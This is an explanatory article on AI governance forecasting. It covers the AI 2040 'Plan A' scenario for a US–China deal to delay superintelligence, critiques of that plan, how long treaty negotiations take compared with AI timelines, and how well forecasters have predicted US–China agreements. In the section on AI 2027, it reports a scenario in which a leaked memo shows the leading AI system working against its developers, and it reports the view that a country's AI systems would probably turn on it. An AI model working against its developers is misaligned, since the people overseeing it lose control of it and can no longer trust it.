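Some researchers write detailed scenarios instead of estimating a probability. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the American non-profit AI Futures Project, describes a deal between the United States and China in 2029. In the scenario, governments delay superintelligence for a decade. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) say in announcing the plan that it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

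They call the proposal Plan A and stress that it is a recommendation, not a prediction. Companies would publish almost everything about their AI research, so that other countries could see whether anyone was racing ahead. Firms elsewhere could use the published research to catch up. In a summary of an interview with the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another. Monitoring hardware would at first cost less than $10 billion.

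Under the plan, the parties would also agree to destroy data centres built after the deal if it collapsed. Computing power would keep growing during the pause, so the race could otherwise restart with 10 or even 100 times as much as before.

The announcement attributes the delay to "decisive action on the part of the US and Chinese governments" but doesn't explain why they become willing to act. In the interview, the deal starts with a decision by an American president in 2028 or 2029. Kokotajlo argues that such a president would have selfish reasons to want a deal, because he thinks a country's own AI systems would probably turn on it under current conditions, while its nuclear weapons are very unlikely to. He expects the cooperation to resemble the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, with hundreds of officials in constant contact, more than a treaty that leaders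 sign before going home. He also thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), an earlier scenario by the same group, gives a more specific cause. It has two endings, a race and a slowdown. In both, a leaked memo reveals evidence that the leading American AI system is working against its developers. In the slowdown ending, officials rein in the company, and the United States and China reach a deal the following summer. The trigger is a warning shot that hurts nobody, and it is easy to attribute because the evidence comes from inside the company.

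In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that Plan A avoids the hardest bargaining. The plan offers China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which might persuade Beijing but would be very hard to sell in Washington. A deal that preserved the American lead would have the opposite problem. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan is only half a deal because it explains how governments would monitor each other's computing but not how they would make decisions together. Governments that could monitor every chip might still disagree about when it was safe to resume.

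Kokotajlo's group, which wrote Plan A, puts the chance of the plan or something like it at only 5 to 20 per cent, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that it was still worth recommending a good policy to an audience that would probably not listen. The group's low estimate deserves some weight because advocates usually have a motive to make their proposals sound likely. But the estimate has no stated deadline, and "something like it" could cover a much weaker deal.

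### Treaty lags and AI progress

An agreement may come too late if the AI systems it is meant to prevent are built first. In autumn 2026, the median forecast among about 1,900 Metaculus forecasters was that the first general AI system would arrive in November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028.

Suppose that formal talks on a treaty opened in January 2027, which neither government has proposed. They would end

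- in July 2028 at the pace of the Antarctic Treaty;
- in July 2029 at the pace of SALT I;
- in October 2030 at the median pace;
- in November 2039 at the pace of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

If negotiations moved at the median pace, governments would sign an agreement a month before the Metaculus date but would still have to ratify it. If Kokotajlo is right, only negotiations as quick as those for the Antarctic Treaty or New START would finish in time.

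The forecasts of AI progress are not very consistent with each other. The median Metaculus forecast for the first "weakly general" AI is September 2027, and on a separate question the median forecast is that superintelligence follows about 28 months later. Adding the two medians puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before forecasters on the same site expect the first general AI. Medians can't strictly be added, and different people answer different questions, but the mismatch is a good reason not to plan a treaty around any one date.

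Verification could add to the lag. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which inspectors rerun part of a company's declared work to check whether its records are true. This method needs a data centre that both countries trust not to leak secrets, and they list building one among the tasks to start early. If governments refused to sign until such a site was running, the lag would include the years needed to build it.

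Governments could get some of the benefits of an agreement sooner by restraining themselves while they negotiate. The nuclear testing pause of 1958 to 1961 was informal and fragile, but for nearly three years it had much of the effect of a treaty.

### How well forecasters have done on diplomacy

Forecasters have a mixed record on agreements between the United States and China. Good Judgment Open (2025), another forecasting site, asked when the two would next reach a trade agreement, and counted a joint statement as one. The crowd's final forecast gave a 51 per cent chance to the correct period, before 25 July 2025, and 35 per cent to the eight weeks after it.

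Traders did worse before the Beijing summit in May 2026. On 13 May they put the chance that Trump would announce a tariff cut by 22 May at 72 per cent, and the chance that he would relax AI export restrictions at 49 per cent. By 18 May both had fallen to 10 per cent on Polymarket. A bilateral trade board, which they had given a 47 per cent chance, did go ahead. Traders expected too much from the summit, perhaps because the news was full of hopeful speculation. Only $151 had been traded on the AI bet by 13 May, so one person with a modest sum could have set the price. The two governments announced an AI channel that September, four months after the deadline.

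Forecasts of an AI treaty itself appear more accurate but are less informative. On one question, Metaculus users gave a US–China AI treaty a 1 per cent chance, and none was agreed. Anyone who always predicts no treaty will score very well until the first one arrives. If ten independent questions each had a true chance of 10 per cent, all ten would still end without a treaty 35 per cent of the time. At a true chance of 5 per cent, that would happen 60 per cent of the time. A run of correct "no treaty" forecasts therefore can't show whether the true chance over the next few years is 5 or 10 per cent, and the forecasters have never had a successful AI treaty to learn from.
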